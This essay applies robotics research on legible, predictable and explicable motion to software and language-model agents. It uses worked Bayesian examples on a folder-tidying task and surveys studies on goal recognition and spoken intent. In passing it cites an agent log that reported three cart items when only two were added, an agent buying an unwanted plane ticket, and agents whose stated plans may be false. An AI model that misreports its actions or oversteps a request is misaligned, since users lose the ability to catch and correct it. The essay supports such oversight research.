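# Making software and language-model agents readable to their users: what carries over from legible robots

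## Legibility in robots and what changes in software

In robotics, legibility is how quickly and confidently a watcher can infer a robot's goal from what the robot has done so far. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand side by side on a table. If the hand moves in a straight line, much of its path would suit the left-hand cup almost as well, so the watcher has to wait to see which cup it is reaching for. Swinging out to the right and then curving in makes the path longer, but it lets the watcher rule out the left-hand cup almost from the start. A person working beside the robot can then begin their own part of the job sooner.

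AI systems now also act on people's behalf in software, on web pages and in files. Their users have much the same need to see early what the system is doing, often so they can stop it.

### Legible, predictable, explicable

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates legibility from predictability, though the two sound like the same thing in ordinary speech. Behaviour is predictable to the extent that it matches what a watcher who already knows the goal expects. A watcher who knows the arm is going for the right-hand cup expects a straight reach, because people expect a sensible actor to move efficiently, so the swing to the right looks odd. The swing makes the motion more legible but less predictable, so a designer sometimes has to choose between the two.

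Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tried this with a real robot and 18 people filling tea orders. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one it was going for and gather the matching ingredients. When the two candidate cups stood close together, participants worked out the right one in 33% less time with the curved reach than with the efficient one. When the cups stood far apart, the curve made no difference, since the efficient reach was already clear enough. Even with the cups close together, total task time was not significantly lower, and the videos showed some participants guessing early and then glancing back at the arm to make sure.

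The experiment also included a motion designed only to reach the cup without hitting anything. The motion wandered, and some participants saw a purpose in this. One thought the robot was searching before it settled on a cup, and another felt tricked. People infer goals from behaviour even when nobody designed it to convey them.

Explicability is how closely an agent's plan matches the plan the user would expect, given how the user understands the task and the agent. Suppose a user asks a robot for the right-hand cup, and the robot goes around the table to pick it up from the far side because its elbow would hit a wall on the near side. The user knows the goal but not how far the elbow sticks out, so the detour looks stupid. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, use a similar case, in which a robot crosses a grid of squares with an arm that might strike the wall.

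For a reaching arm, explicability and predictability nearly coincide, because a designer can assume that everyone expects the shorter path. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that tasks are harder: people's expectations about how to carry out a task differ vastly, and a model of those expectations learnt from a crowd may not fit the individual who happens to be watching. (The vocabulary is not quite settled, either. Chakraborti and colleagues, like *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), use "predictability" for how well a watcher can foresee the rest of a behaviour from its beginning. In that sense the trip round the table becomes predictable once the robot is halfway round, and it is still inexplicable.)

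Any attempt to be legible depends on an observer model, the agent's assumption about how a watcher infers its goal from its actions. The arm swings right because its planning software models a watcher who expects efficient movement and will therefore rule out the left-hand cup. Planners turn this assumption into a numerical score and search for the motion that scores highest. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström describe the model as the robot's estimate of what the observer thinks the robot's goal is.

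The estimate can be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, showed people videos of a dot moving toward one of two targets, with a wider swing in some videos than in others. A moderate swing helped viewers identify the target, but when the swing was very wide, those who saw the first half of the motion were less confident about the goal and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither target. Viewers stopped comparing the two targets when the path became too strange, which the observer model did not allow for.

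### Showing doubt and inability

If a robot grasps a cup that is too heavy to lift and simply stops, a watcher can't tell what it was trying to do. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, wrote a planner that keeps the hand in place and moves the rest of the arm in the direction the hand would have gone. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises, which shows both what the robot is attempting and why it is failing. People who watched these motions identified the task and the obstacle better than people who watched a robot repeat the failed action, and were also more willing to work with the robot in future.

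A robot can also be able to lift a cup but unsure whether it is the right one. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, note that a robot which performs every action with the same motion may look more certain than its perception warrants. They combined approaches, pauses, retreats, probing and twitches into arm movements that expressed states such as confidence, curiosity and hesitance, and for every movement the intended state was the viewers' most common answer. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) reviews earlier work that supports this idea, including a study by Hough and Schlangen in which observers judged a simple robot's uncertainty more reliably when the designers had built the robot to express it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the tea orders, because correctly naming a state in a video doesn't show that a person would act well on it. The idea still matters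 for software, where an action has no visible manner, so a mouse click looks the same whether the page offered one plausible button or three.

### How software agents work

A software agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that carries out tasks by acting in software. A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers connect it to a program that treats some of that text as instructions, and the two run in a loop:

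1. The model receives the user's request along with a description of the current situation, such as the text of a web page, a screenshot or the contents of a file.
2. It writes a tool call, which is one structured request to run a command, use a program or change data.
3. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result.
4. The model takes in the result and writes the next tool call, until it produces a final answer or somebody stops it.

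A computer-use agent works through a screen by clicking, typing and scrolling. A browser agent does the same on web pages. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner as examples, with ordering groceries, reserving restaurants and booking flights as typical tasks. A coding agent edits files and runs commands to write or change programs. If asked to fix a failing test, it might search for the relevant function, edit it, run the test, get an error message and edit again. It can repeat this cycle dozens of times before it reports anything to the user.

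An agent shows its user a trace, which is a record of its plans, actions, explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the trace of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent with a fairly typical interface. One panel shows the planned steps, a line of text for each action, and summaries of groups of actions. Another shows the live browser and past screenshots.

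### What changes without an arm

A robot arm has to move to fetch a cup, and anyone watching can see it move. A software agent has no body, so users can't see its work until someone designs a way to show it. Designers have a freedom that roboticists lack, because a screen can show a whole plan at once, but users see only what the designers choose to display.

Software actions are also discrete. A robot's hand can lean a few degrees toward one cup, giving a watcher a clue to its goal before it arrives, but pressing a "Send" button has no intermediate stage for a user to see. An agent might still reveal its goal through the order of its steps. Persiani and Hellström extended legibility from arm movements to plans made of separate symbolic steps, and found that legible plans are generally less efficient and that some kinds of task allow less legibility than others. Speed makes software agents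 even harder to follow, because a coding agent can search and change several files in the time a person takes to read a sentence about one of them.

Unlike many robot arms, a software agent can use language. It can write that it will compare prices on three sites and stop before paying, which states directly what a robot's curved reach could only hint at. If users read every line and every line were true, they would have little need for revealing movements. But a sentence about an action can be false because it is separate from the action, whereas the curve is part of fetching the cup. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, one participant was ordering a pizza through the agent. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the online cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

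The robotics experiments also assumed that somebody was watching. In the tea-order study, the participant stood by the robot and needed to know which cup was coming. Of the twelve people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, all employees of a large technology firm, eight wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, largely because it was slow. An agent can work too fast for users to follow each step and still take too long for them to keep watching. Someone who returns after ten minutes, perhaps from checking on other agents, has to reconstruct what happened. One participant complained that after missing the moment "it's hard for me to go back." A measure timed from the start of the motion is of little use for assessing how well a returning user can understand what the agent did.

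When a robot moves a cup, the user can see where it went, but when a software agent deletes a database record or changes an account setting, the change may not appear in the window the user has open. Omissions are even harder to spot, because a list of the agent's actions doesn't include what it failed to do. One task in the same study was to collect every appetiser with tuna from a recipe site. In most of the failed runs, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible.

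Some steps are also irreversible, meaning that the user cannot undo their effects or can do so only with great effort or expense. Robots can break things too, but a wrong guess in the tea-order experiment wasted little more than time. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

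### "Legibility of agent activity"

OpenAI's white paper "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" brought the word "legibility" into AI governance. It proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, one of which is "Legibility of Agent Activity". The rationale is that users who know more about an agent's actions and internal reasoning can more easily notice that something has gone wrong and intervene, either during the task or afterwards.

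Shavit and colleagues describe several things that companies deploying agents could show users. One is the chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before acting. Another is what the agent receives from its tools and from other agents, which might reveal an outsider's attempt to manipulate it. A third is a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent down less than asking for approval does, but the user may read an entry only after the action is taken, so Shavit and colleagues want actions left to later review to be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

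They acknowledged that early research had found models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write out, and that asking a model to justify itself afterwards is likely to produce an invented account. Length was already a problem in 2023, when agents were starting to produce thousands of words per action. At 250 words a minute, two thousand words take eight minutes to read. They suggested, as one remedy, having a second AI system read the logs.

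The white paper's notion of legibility differs from the roboticists'. In robotics, an experimenter measures legibility by how soon and how confidently a watcher names the right cup. In the white paper, it depends mostly on what the deploying company makes available. A complete and accurate log could meet the white paper's standard without helping the user understand the agent. Shavit and colleagues come close to conceding this when they list, as an open question, how users can pick out the likely mistakes among an agent's many actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who cite the practice, conclude more bluntly that describing and summarising an agent's steps, as many interfaces do, creates "an illusion of accountability". Later governance work has moved further from the individual user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs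 as ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

A user in the middle of a task needs something closer to the roboticists' notion, but with a stricter deadline. A tea-order participant who recognised the cup late merely started late, whereas the owner of the ticket to Japan understands what the agent did but can no longer do anything about it. The test is therefore whether the user understands early enough to change the outcome by stopping the agent, correcting it or taking over. This test applies to any means of making an agent understandable, such as a revealing action, a sentence, a status display or an approval prompt. The time margin is how long the user has to act, from when a mistake becomes visible to when nobody can prevent its effect.

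## Choosing actions that reveal the goal

Suppose a user tells a software agent to "tidy this folder". The agent might take that to mean archiving the old files or deleting them, and the user would like to know which before it moves or deletes anything. The agent could write out its plan, but users can miss what it writes or have reason to doubt it, so it matters how much they can learn from its actions alone. Roboticists have ways of scoring this, which are illustrated below using the folder example, with invented numbers throughout.

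### What a watcher infers

A watcher starts with some idea of what the agent might be up to and revises it as actions come in. Bayes' rule describes the revision:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(actions)

P(goal) is the prior, or how likely the watcher thought the goal was before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. P(actions) is the same for every goal and only makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

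Say the user thinks archiving and deleting are equally likely, a prior of 0.5 each. The agent then creates a folder called "Archive". An agent that means to archive would do this with probability 0.6, and an agent that means to delete would do it with probability 0.05. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.3 and 0.025. Archiving's share of the total is 0.3 ÷ 0.325, so this one command raises the user's belief that the agent means to archive from 0.5 to about 0.92. Listing the files, sorting them by date and selecting the old ones are equally likely under both goals, so these actions don't change the user's belief.

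For a robot arm, the likelihoods come from the cost of the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that watchers expect efficient motion, and that the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. To judge a half-finished movement, they take the cost so far, add the cheapest way of finishing from there, and compare the total with the cheapest path from the start:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost so far − cheapest cost from here) ÷ exp(−cheapest cost from the start) × P(goal)

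The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to the left-hand cup, that cup is unlikely to be the goal.

### When the evidence arrives

A legible movement makes the right goal probable early. Dragan and colleagues therefore score a path by averaging the probability that the watcher gives to the true goal over the whole movement, with early moments counting for more:

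Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) sets the weights. A simple choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time, so the weight falls steadily to zero by the end of the movement. For an agent that takes separate steps, a sum replaces the integral. If the agent takes four steps before it touches any file, the weights can be 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Step | Weight | Folder created first | Belief in archiving | Folder created last | Belief in archiving |
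|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Create "Archive" | 0.92 | List files | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | List files | 0.92 | Sort by date | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | Sort by date | 0.92 | Select old files | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | Select old files | 0.92 | Create "Archive" | 0.92 |
| Weighted score | | | 0.92 | | 0.54 |

Both columns contain the same four actions, so the clearer order adds no steps. A robot arm has to travel further to be legible, whereas a software agent can sometimes become legible by reordering steps that don't depend on one another. A user who sees the folder first also has three more steps to object if they didn't want an archive.

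Unfortunately, this trick works only when the agent's goal is harmless. An agent that intends to delete the files has no equivalent of the "Archive" folder to reveal its goal early. It lists, sorts, selects and deletes the files, and the user's estimate of the probability of deletion stays at 0.5 until they are gone.

The folder's absence could give some warning of deletion. If an archiving agent creates the folder first with probability 0.6, it starts with something else with probability 0.4, while a deleting agent starts with something else with probability 0.95. A watcher who takes this into account and sees the agent list files first should raise their belief that it is deleting to 0.70. (The table leaves this out by treating listing as neutral.) But the watcher would have to know the agent's habits and notice that it had not created the folder. Dragan and Srinivasa raise the possibility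 of teaching people over time what to expect from a robot, and *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) suggests that a model of legibility can carry a watcher's beliefs from one interaction to the next. Someone who uses the same coding agent every day might learn its habits, though an update could change them.

### Scoring a single action

The weighted score needs the whole path in advance, which a web agent often doesn't have because its next step depends on what the last page returned. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a score for one action at a time. It deals with robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user pushes a joystick, and the robot guesses which object they want and helps move the arm toward it. The robot has no goal of its own, so its motion has to reveal what it thinks the user's goal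 is. This is closer to the folder example than a robot fetching a cup is, because the user who asked for a tidy folder also needs to know how the agent understood the request.

The score compares the goal the robot has inferred with the rival goal that would best explain the same action:

L(action) = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | best rival goal)

For creating the "Archive" folder, the score is log(0.6 ÷ 0.05), or log 12, which is about 2.5. For listing files it is zero, because the action fits both goals equally. A negative score means that the action points toward the wrong goal. With only two goals, the score equals the change in the logarithm of the watcher's odds. Odds of 12 to 1 correspond to the probability of 0.92 given earlier.

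At each moment, the robot picks the action with the highest value of λ × L plus a term for progress toward the goal. The weight λ sets how much clarity counts. When λ is zero, the robot takes the most direct route. In the folder example, creating the archive and listing the files are both necessary steps, so if they count equally as progress, any λ above zero makes the agent create the archive first.

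Liu and colleagues tried this with 20 people who steered a dot on a screen toward one of two targets that were close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants said which target they thought the system had inferred. With direct assistance, they were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. They were right 96% of the time with λ at 5 and 99% with λ at 10, though some disliked the stronger setting because they found it too assertive. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm. With legible assistance, their joystick input fell by 27% and the task took 12% longer, about 11 seconds instead of 10.

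So people can read a machine's understanding of their wishes from how it moves, at least when there are two targets. Liu and colleagues did not directly test a robot that is confident and mistaken, which is the case that matters most for correction. They point out that legible, forceful help could make a wrong belief easier to see but also harder to override.

### Plans made of symbolic steps

Persiani and Hellström's version of legibility for symbolic plans suits commands better than one made for robot arms. It relies on classical planning, where each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. "Move this file to Archive" fits that description well because the file and the folder must exist beforehand, and the file is in Archive afterwards.

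For each candidate goal, the model watcher uses an ordinary planning program to find the shortest plan, and then the shortest plan that includes the actions seen so far. Dividing the first length by the second gives 1 if the actions lie on an efficient route to the goal, and less than 1 if they are a detour. Suppose deleting takes four steps (list, sort, select, delete). An agent that also creates an "Archive" folder needs five, so the ratio is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, for deleting and 1 for archiving. An exponential function then turns these ratios into probabilities, and a parameter called the temperature sets how much a small difference between them matters. The probability that the goal is archiving is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.1, but 0.55 at a temperature of 1. Someone has to choose the temperature, and the agent's estimate of how clear it has been depends heavily on that choice.

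In this model, the new folder suggests archiving because creating it would be a wasted command for an agent that was about to delete, but a person infers this mainly from the word "Archive". If the agent had called the folder "x7", the model could give the same result, but the user would have learnt much less. Names carry a lot of the meaning in software, and a watcher model based only on the efficiency of commands misses it.

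To find a legible plan, Persiani and Hellström have a planner generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. They score each plan by computing the watcher's beliefs after every step, averaging the results, and subtracting a penalty for length. They tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems per domain and four candidate goals per problem. Without the penalty, plans in the logistics domain were 3.1 times as legible as the optimal plan by their measure, and 3.2 times as long. In blocks-world, where the task is to stack blocks, legibility rose 2.4-fold and length more than sixfold, because some loops of actions kept strengthening the watcher's belief without bringing the goal closer. In the campus domain, which has very short plans, legibility rose by 32% with 10% more steps. In intrusion detection, legibility did not rise when the watcher saw everything.

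With the heaviest length penalty they tried, the chosen plans were about as short as possible and legibility rose by only 1% on average, which is discouraging for the folder trick. The penalty still lets the method pick a clearer plan of the same length, so the small gain suggests that reorderings that add no length were rare in these domains or did little good, though the planner may also have missed some. Everyday computer tasks may offer more of them, since many of their steps can happen in any order, but nobody has counted. The watcher in these tests was a program, and Persiani and Hellström leave the question of whether people would agree with its judgements to future work.

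### Distance from the plan the user expected

An agent that rearranges its work to be clear may also look strange. Explicability is the measure for this, and Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define it as a distance between the agent's plan and the plan the user expected. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest value of

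cost of the plan + distance from the expected plan

The sum includes the plan's cost because the user may expect the agent to do something impossible or very high-cost. Several plans may seem equally natural to the user, so *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) measures the distance from the agent's plan to the nearest plan that would be optimal if the user's picture of the agent were right.

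Kulkarni and colleagues combine three distances. The simplest compares the sets of actions:

action distance = 1 − (actions in both plans ÷ actions in either plan)

Suppose the user expects the agent to create a folder, select the old files and move them. The agent takes these three actions but also lists and sorts the files. Three actions appear in both plans and five appear in at least one, so the first measure gives a distance of 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The second measure compares the links between actions, where one action produces what the next one needs. The third compares the state of the world after each step. To weigh the three measures, Kulkarni and colleagues ask people to label every action in a set of plans as explicable or not, then fit a formula to the labels.

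Creating the "Archive" folder first doesn't change the action distance, which ignores order. The state comparison does depend on order, and here it favours creating the folder first because this user expects it then. A user who expected the agent to look through the files first would probably not mind the folder appearing a little early. A coding agent that wrote the release notes for a bug before finding it would be more puzzling, even if that clearly revealed the goal.

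A plan that starts out explicable can also become inexplicable later. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Other drivers expect the first two actions, but the third makes no sense. An agent must therefore look at its whole plan to judge how explicable it is.

Robotics researchers mostly studied legibility and explicability separately, and *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation* traces this to a simplifying assumption on each side. Explicability researchers assumed that the watcher has only one model of the agent in mind, while legibility researchers assumed that the watcher rules out the agent working in some unfamiliar way. But real watchers do consider that possibility. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when the dot swung very wide, people thought it was heading for neither target. They therefore capped how inefficient the path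 could be, which limited how much the planner could exaggerate. A software agent could have a similar cap on how many unexpected steps it takes for clarity.

### Where this breaks down in software

Most low-level actions fit almost every goal. Planning researchers measure this ambiguity with "worst-case distinctiveness". *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it, for two goals, as the length of the longest opening sequence of actions that plans for both goals share. In the folder example it is three, because an archiving agent and a deleting agent can both start by listing, sorting and selecting. For a coding agent it could be very large, because the agent may read dozens of files before its first edit, and reading a file fits nearly any goal.

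The same work suggests changing the environment when the agent's choices can't reveal its goal. In its example, a robot on a grid can move straight ahead for a while without committing to a goal. Removing that move forces the robot to turn left or right immediately, so its first action shows an observer where it is going. Changing a kitchen this way is hard, but changing software is fairly easy because developers write the agent's tools. They could replace a general "select files" command with two commands, one for selecting files to archive and one for selecting files to delete. The first selection would then reveal the goal even when the goal is to delete, which reordering could not achieve. However, this is close to having the agent state its intent in words, and a command's label can be wrong, as any statement can.

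A revealing action also helps only if someone sees it. Persiani and Hellström simulated this by randomly hiding parts of the plan from the watcher. In logistics, the gain in legibility shrank from 3.1 times to 1.7 times when they hid 20% of the plan, and to 1.15 times when they hid 80%. In intrusion detection, however, the gain grew slightly as they hid more, so they conclude that legibility on real data is difficult to predict.

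*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a version that is more promising for users who look away and come back. The agent chooses actions that reveal its goal from the current situation and current action alone, so the user doesn't need to have seen what came before. An "Archive" folder works a little like this because it is still there when the user returns, whereas the curve of a robot arm's motion is visible only while the arm is moving. By this reasoning, agents should prefer clues that last, such as a well-named folder or code branch, over clues that exist only as a click.

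A more serious difficulty is that the list of possible goals is endless, while the formulas above need a fixed set of candidates. A fixed set is reasonable with two cups on a table, but "Tidy this folder" could also mean compressing the old files into a new folder and deleting the originals. Suppose all three readings have the same prior, and creating the "Archive" folder has probability 0.6 under both this third reading and plain archiving. Then the belief in each of those two readings after the first step is 0.48. The single-action score drops from 2.5 to zero, because the action is now equally likely under the best rival reading.

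If the user has thought of the third reading but the agent's model of the user leaves it out, the agent will overestimate how clear it has been. The reverse is worse, because the user becomes confident in a wrong guess and would have been better off unsure. A user who has only archiving and deleting in mind sees the folder appear, becomes 92% sure that the files are safe, and perhaps stops watching while the agent compresses the files and deletes the originals.

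*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle open-ended goals, though its robot infers what a person is cooking rather than revealing its own goal. A language model proposes possible goals and scores how well each fits the person's actions and stated preferences. After each new action, it drops goals that no longer fit and adds new ones that do. The robot can also ask a question when it remains unsure. In cooking tasks, mostly simulated, this led to significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions or only language. A software agent could apply the method to itself, using a language model to list the goals a person watching its steps might suspect. The language model can also take into account what the word "Archive" suggests, which the cost-based watcher ignores.

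### Language models as stand-in watchers

Whether this would work depends on how well language models recognise goals from actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on classical planning problems, with no training or worked examples. Each problem listed candidate goals, about 14 on average, and some of the agent's actions. The model had to assign a probability to each goal and name the most likely one, or several if they tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that counts "landmarks", actions that every plan for a given goal must include.

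| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did best among the language models, ahead of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. GPT-4o hardly improved as it saw more actions. Qwen often returned nothing usable.

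The left-hand column matters most for legibility, and it overstates how well the language models did. Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS named almost five goals per problem on average, while the landmark program named 1.3. If an answer earns less credit the more goals it names, GPT-OSS falls to 28% and GPT-5.4 to 15%, against 39% for the landmark program. Gusmão and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident when given few actions, and that the order of the candidate list affected which goal they favoured. An agent that used such a model as its observer could easily misjudge how clear its first few steps had been.

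There are reasons not to read too much into these figures. The 10% was a random selection from the whole plan, whereas a user would see the opening steps. The prompt also required the models to give their scores before any explanation. Gusmão and colleagues say that asking for the reasoning first might help, but they did not try it. Speed is also a practical difficulty, since GPT-5.4 took around 16 seconds per problem, which adds up if an agent compares several possible next steps before taking each one.

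The problems were also symbolic, with a closed list of goals and no screens. The existing work on real interfaces is about recognising people's goals. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Efros and colleagues, 2024) sets the task of describing in words what a person was trying to do, given a recording of their actions in Android apps and on websites. Without a fixed list of goals there is no single right answer, so the paper also proposes a way to judge whether two descriptions mean the same goal. *Act2Intention* (2026) splits the task into two steps. A model first describes each tap and its purpose in no more than 20 words, using phone screenshots from before and after the tap. A second prompt is then used to infer the person's intentions from those descriptions. The same steps would work on a recording of an agent.

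Even a perfect goal recogniser might be a poor stand-in for the user, because the agent needs to predict what a particular person would conclude, including what that person would miss. A model that infers the goal from a subtle clue in step two will rate that step as clear, even if no ordinary user would have noticed the clue.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this more directly. They gave 20 short descriptions of robots at work to GPT-4 and asked whether a human observer would find the behaviour legible, explicable, predictable or deliberately obscure. On the plain descriptions, GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 human participants. Then they added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of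 the 20 cases. In a parallel test, 20 people watched a video with the robot blurred out, and 75% of them answered correctly. GPT-4 is old and newer models may well pass, but the test is still worth repeating for software agents because their users are often looking at another window.

The folder trick still lacks a direct test on people. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled study that varies how revealing a software agent's actions are and measures what users infer from them. Such a study would not be hard to run. Two groups could watch the same agent carry out the same steps in different orders, with its written messages hidden, and press a stop button as soon as they thought it had misunderstood the request. Some trials would need an agent that had misread "tidy" as "delete", and researchers would count how many people stopped it before it deleted the files.

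## Announcing intent in words

An agent asked to "tidy this folder" could settle most of the user's doubts by saying, "I'll move files older than a year into Archive and delete nothing." This is an intent announcement, a statement in words of what the agent is about to do or is trying to achieve. If the user reads and believes it, the agent hardly needs to arrange its steps to reveal its goal.

### Words and actions compared

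A sentence can clarify what an agent intends when its actions fit more than one goal. When the agent created the "Archive" folder, the user couldn't tell whether it would move the old files there or compress them and delete the originals. Writing "I'll delete nothing" would have ruled out the second. An agent can also announce an unwelcome goal before acting on it, for example by writing "I'll delete the old files" before it has listed any of them. It can also state limits, such as stopping before payment, that are hard to show through any one action.

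An agent can write a sentence easily, so most of the effort falls on the reader. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, draw on research into human teams, which found that talking takes time and mental effort, and that listening is especially hard when people must work out the meaning without context. Someone reading a coding agent's one-line remark about an unfamiliar function must also work out its meaning without context. A new folder in a file list takes almost no reading, but the user has to look at the list to notice it.

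The best argument for actions that reveal intent is still that, unlike sentences, they are part of the work. But an action shows for certain only the step it completes. When an agent creates an "Archive" folder, the user can see that the folder exists but still has to infer that files will go into it. The agent could describe the whole job in a sentence, but that sentence might be false.

This makes the two worth combining. Take the three readings of "tidy" (archive, delete, or compress and delete the originals) as equally likely, again with invented numbers. Suppose an agent that means to archive would announce archiving with probability 0.9, and an agent with either of the other goals would announce it by mistake with probability 0.05. The announcement raises the user's belief in archiving from 0.33 to 0.90. If the agent starts by creating the folder, that belief rises to 0.94, and the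 belief in plain deletion falls below 0.01. If it starts by listing files instead, the belief in archiving falls to 0.84 and the belief in plain deletion rises to 0.11. These figures assume that an agent which misdescribes its plan is no more likely than usual to take misleading steps. Most of the change in the user's belief comes from the announcement, and the first step then confirms it or gives the user a reason to look more closely.

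Once the user has read the agent's announced goal, predictability matters more than legibility. The agent can take the route the user expects without having to trade one for the other, and an odd step will then stand out. Actions that reveal the goal are still useful to a user who missed the announcement or doubts it.

### A robot that speaks and a robot that only pushes

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared speech with action in an experiment where a person and a robot carried a table out of a room. They had to agree on which way to turn the table, because it didn't move if they turned in opposite directions. The better choice was for the robot to face the door, so that its forward sensor could detect the exit. The 151 online participants clicked buttons to choose a direction and watched videos of the result. The researchers nudged them toward the worse choice by pointing out that the table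 was already turned slightly that way.

The robot estimated how likely the person was to give way after such a clash. The version that gave commands also estimated how likely the person was to obey them. The robot used these estimates to decide whether to keep pushing, speak or give way itself.

| What the robot could say | Participants who switched to the better direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
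| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command did significantly better than either alternative, while the difference between 60% and 79% was not statistically significant. People trusted the commanding robot about as much as the silent one. The researchers could not show the same for the robot that claimed to know best, and one participant remarked that "he thinks that he knows better than me." When the robot dropped the "I think" in a follow-up study, 90% switched, which was not significantly more than 79%, and people still doubted the claim.

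Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that participants disbelieved the robot because they had no way to check what it said. They contrast this with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved people's driving. A driver can check such a message by looking at the road. Nikolaidis and colleagues propose that the robot might have done better by explaining that its camera couldn't see the door, but they did not test this.

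For software agents, the experiment is less informative than the 60% and 100% suggest. The silent robot only pulled the other way and didn't choose movements that would reveal its goal, so the experiment didn't compare a clear sentence with a clear action. The command also told the person what to do, whereas an agent announcing its intent says what it will do itself. Most importantly, the experiment counted how many people gave in, which was a good outcome here because the robot knew the better direction. With a software agent, the user usually needs to correct the agent, and a sentence that got every user to go along would be dangerous if the agent had misread the request.

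In an earlier experiment by Clair and Matarić, which Nikolaidis and colleagues describe, the robot came closer to announcing its intent. It said things like "I'll take care of X", assigned tasks to its partner, and offered sympathy or praise. This spoken feedback improved both team performance and people's opinions of the team's work.

The difference between the two spoken lines probably does carry over to software. A user can check a statement like "I'm moving the 40 files you haven't opened since 2024". "I'll organise this in the most efficient way" is the software equivalent of claiming to know best, and it would be true even of an agent about to delete everything.

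### Choosing what to say

During a long task, an agent could report many more details than anyone wants to read. If a coding agent takes fifty actions and describes each in twenty words, the user has a thousand words to read, which takes about four minutes. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a way to choose the few actions most worth mentioning.

Their agent has two models of itself. One contains its actual plan and the beliefs behind it. The other is its observer model, which here contains what the listener thinks the plan and beliefs are. The second model "mirrors" the first, with the same structure but different probabilities. The listener is assumed to know how the agent generally works, including which actions it can take and that it prefers plans that take little effort, but not its current goal.

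The agent scores a possible statement by how far it would move the listener toward the truth:

Information gain = log P(statement | actual plan) − log P(statement, averaged over all plans the listener thinks possible)

Both probabilities come from the listener's model. The gain is high when the statement fits the actual plan much better than it fits the plans the listener has in mind on average. The algorithm then runs as follows:

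1. The agent works out its plan.
2. It lists every combination of N actions from the plan, where N is how many it wants to mention.
3. It computes the information gain of each combination.
4. It picks the combination with the highest gain.
5. It announces those actions in the order in which it will carry them out.

Suppose the agent tidying the folder means to archive, and N is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the three readings are equally likely and that a statement has probability 1 under any plan that includes the action and 0 under any other plan.

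| Statement | Readings it fits | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll list the files" | Archive, delete, compress | 0 |
| "I'll create an Archive folder" | Archive, compress | 0.41 |
| "I'll move the old files to Archive" | Archive | 1.10 |

The agent announces the move, which comes last in its plan and settles the question. It would never announce an action outside its plan, because such an action has probability zero under that plan and a gain of minus infinity. The announcement therefore matches the plan, though the agent may not go on to follow it.

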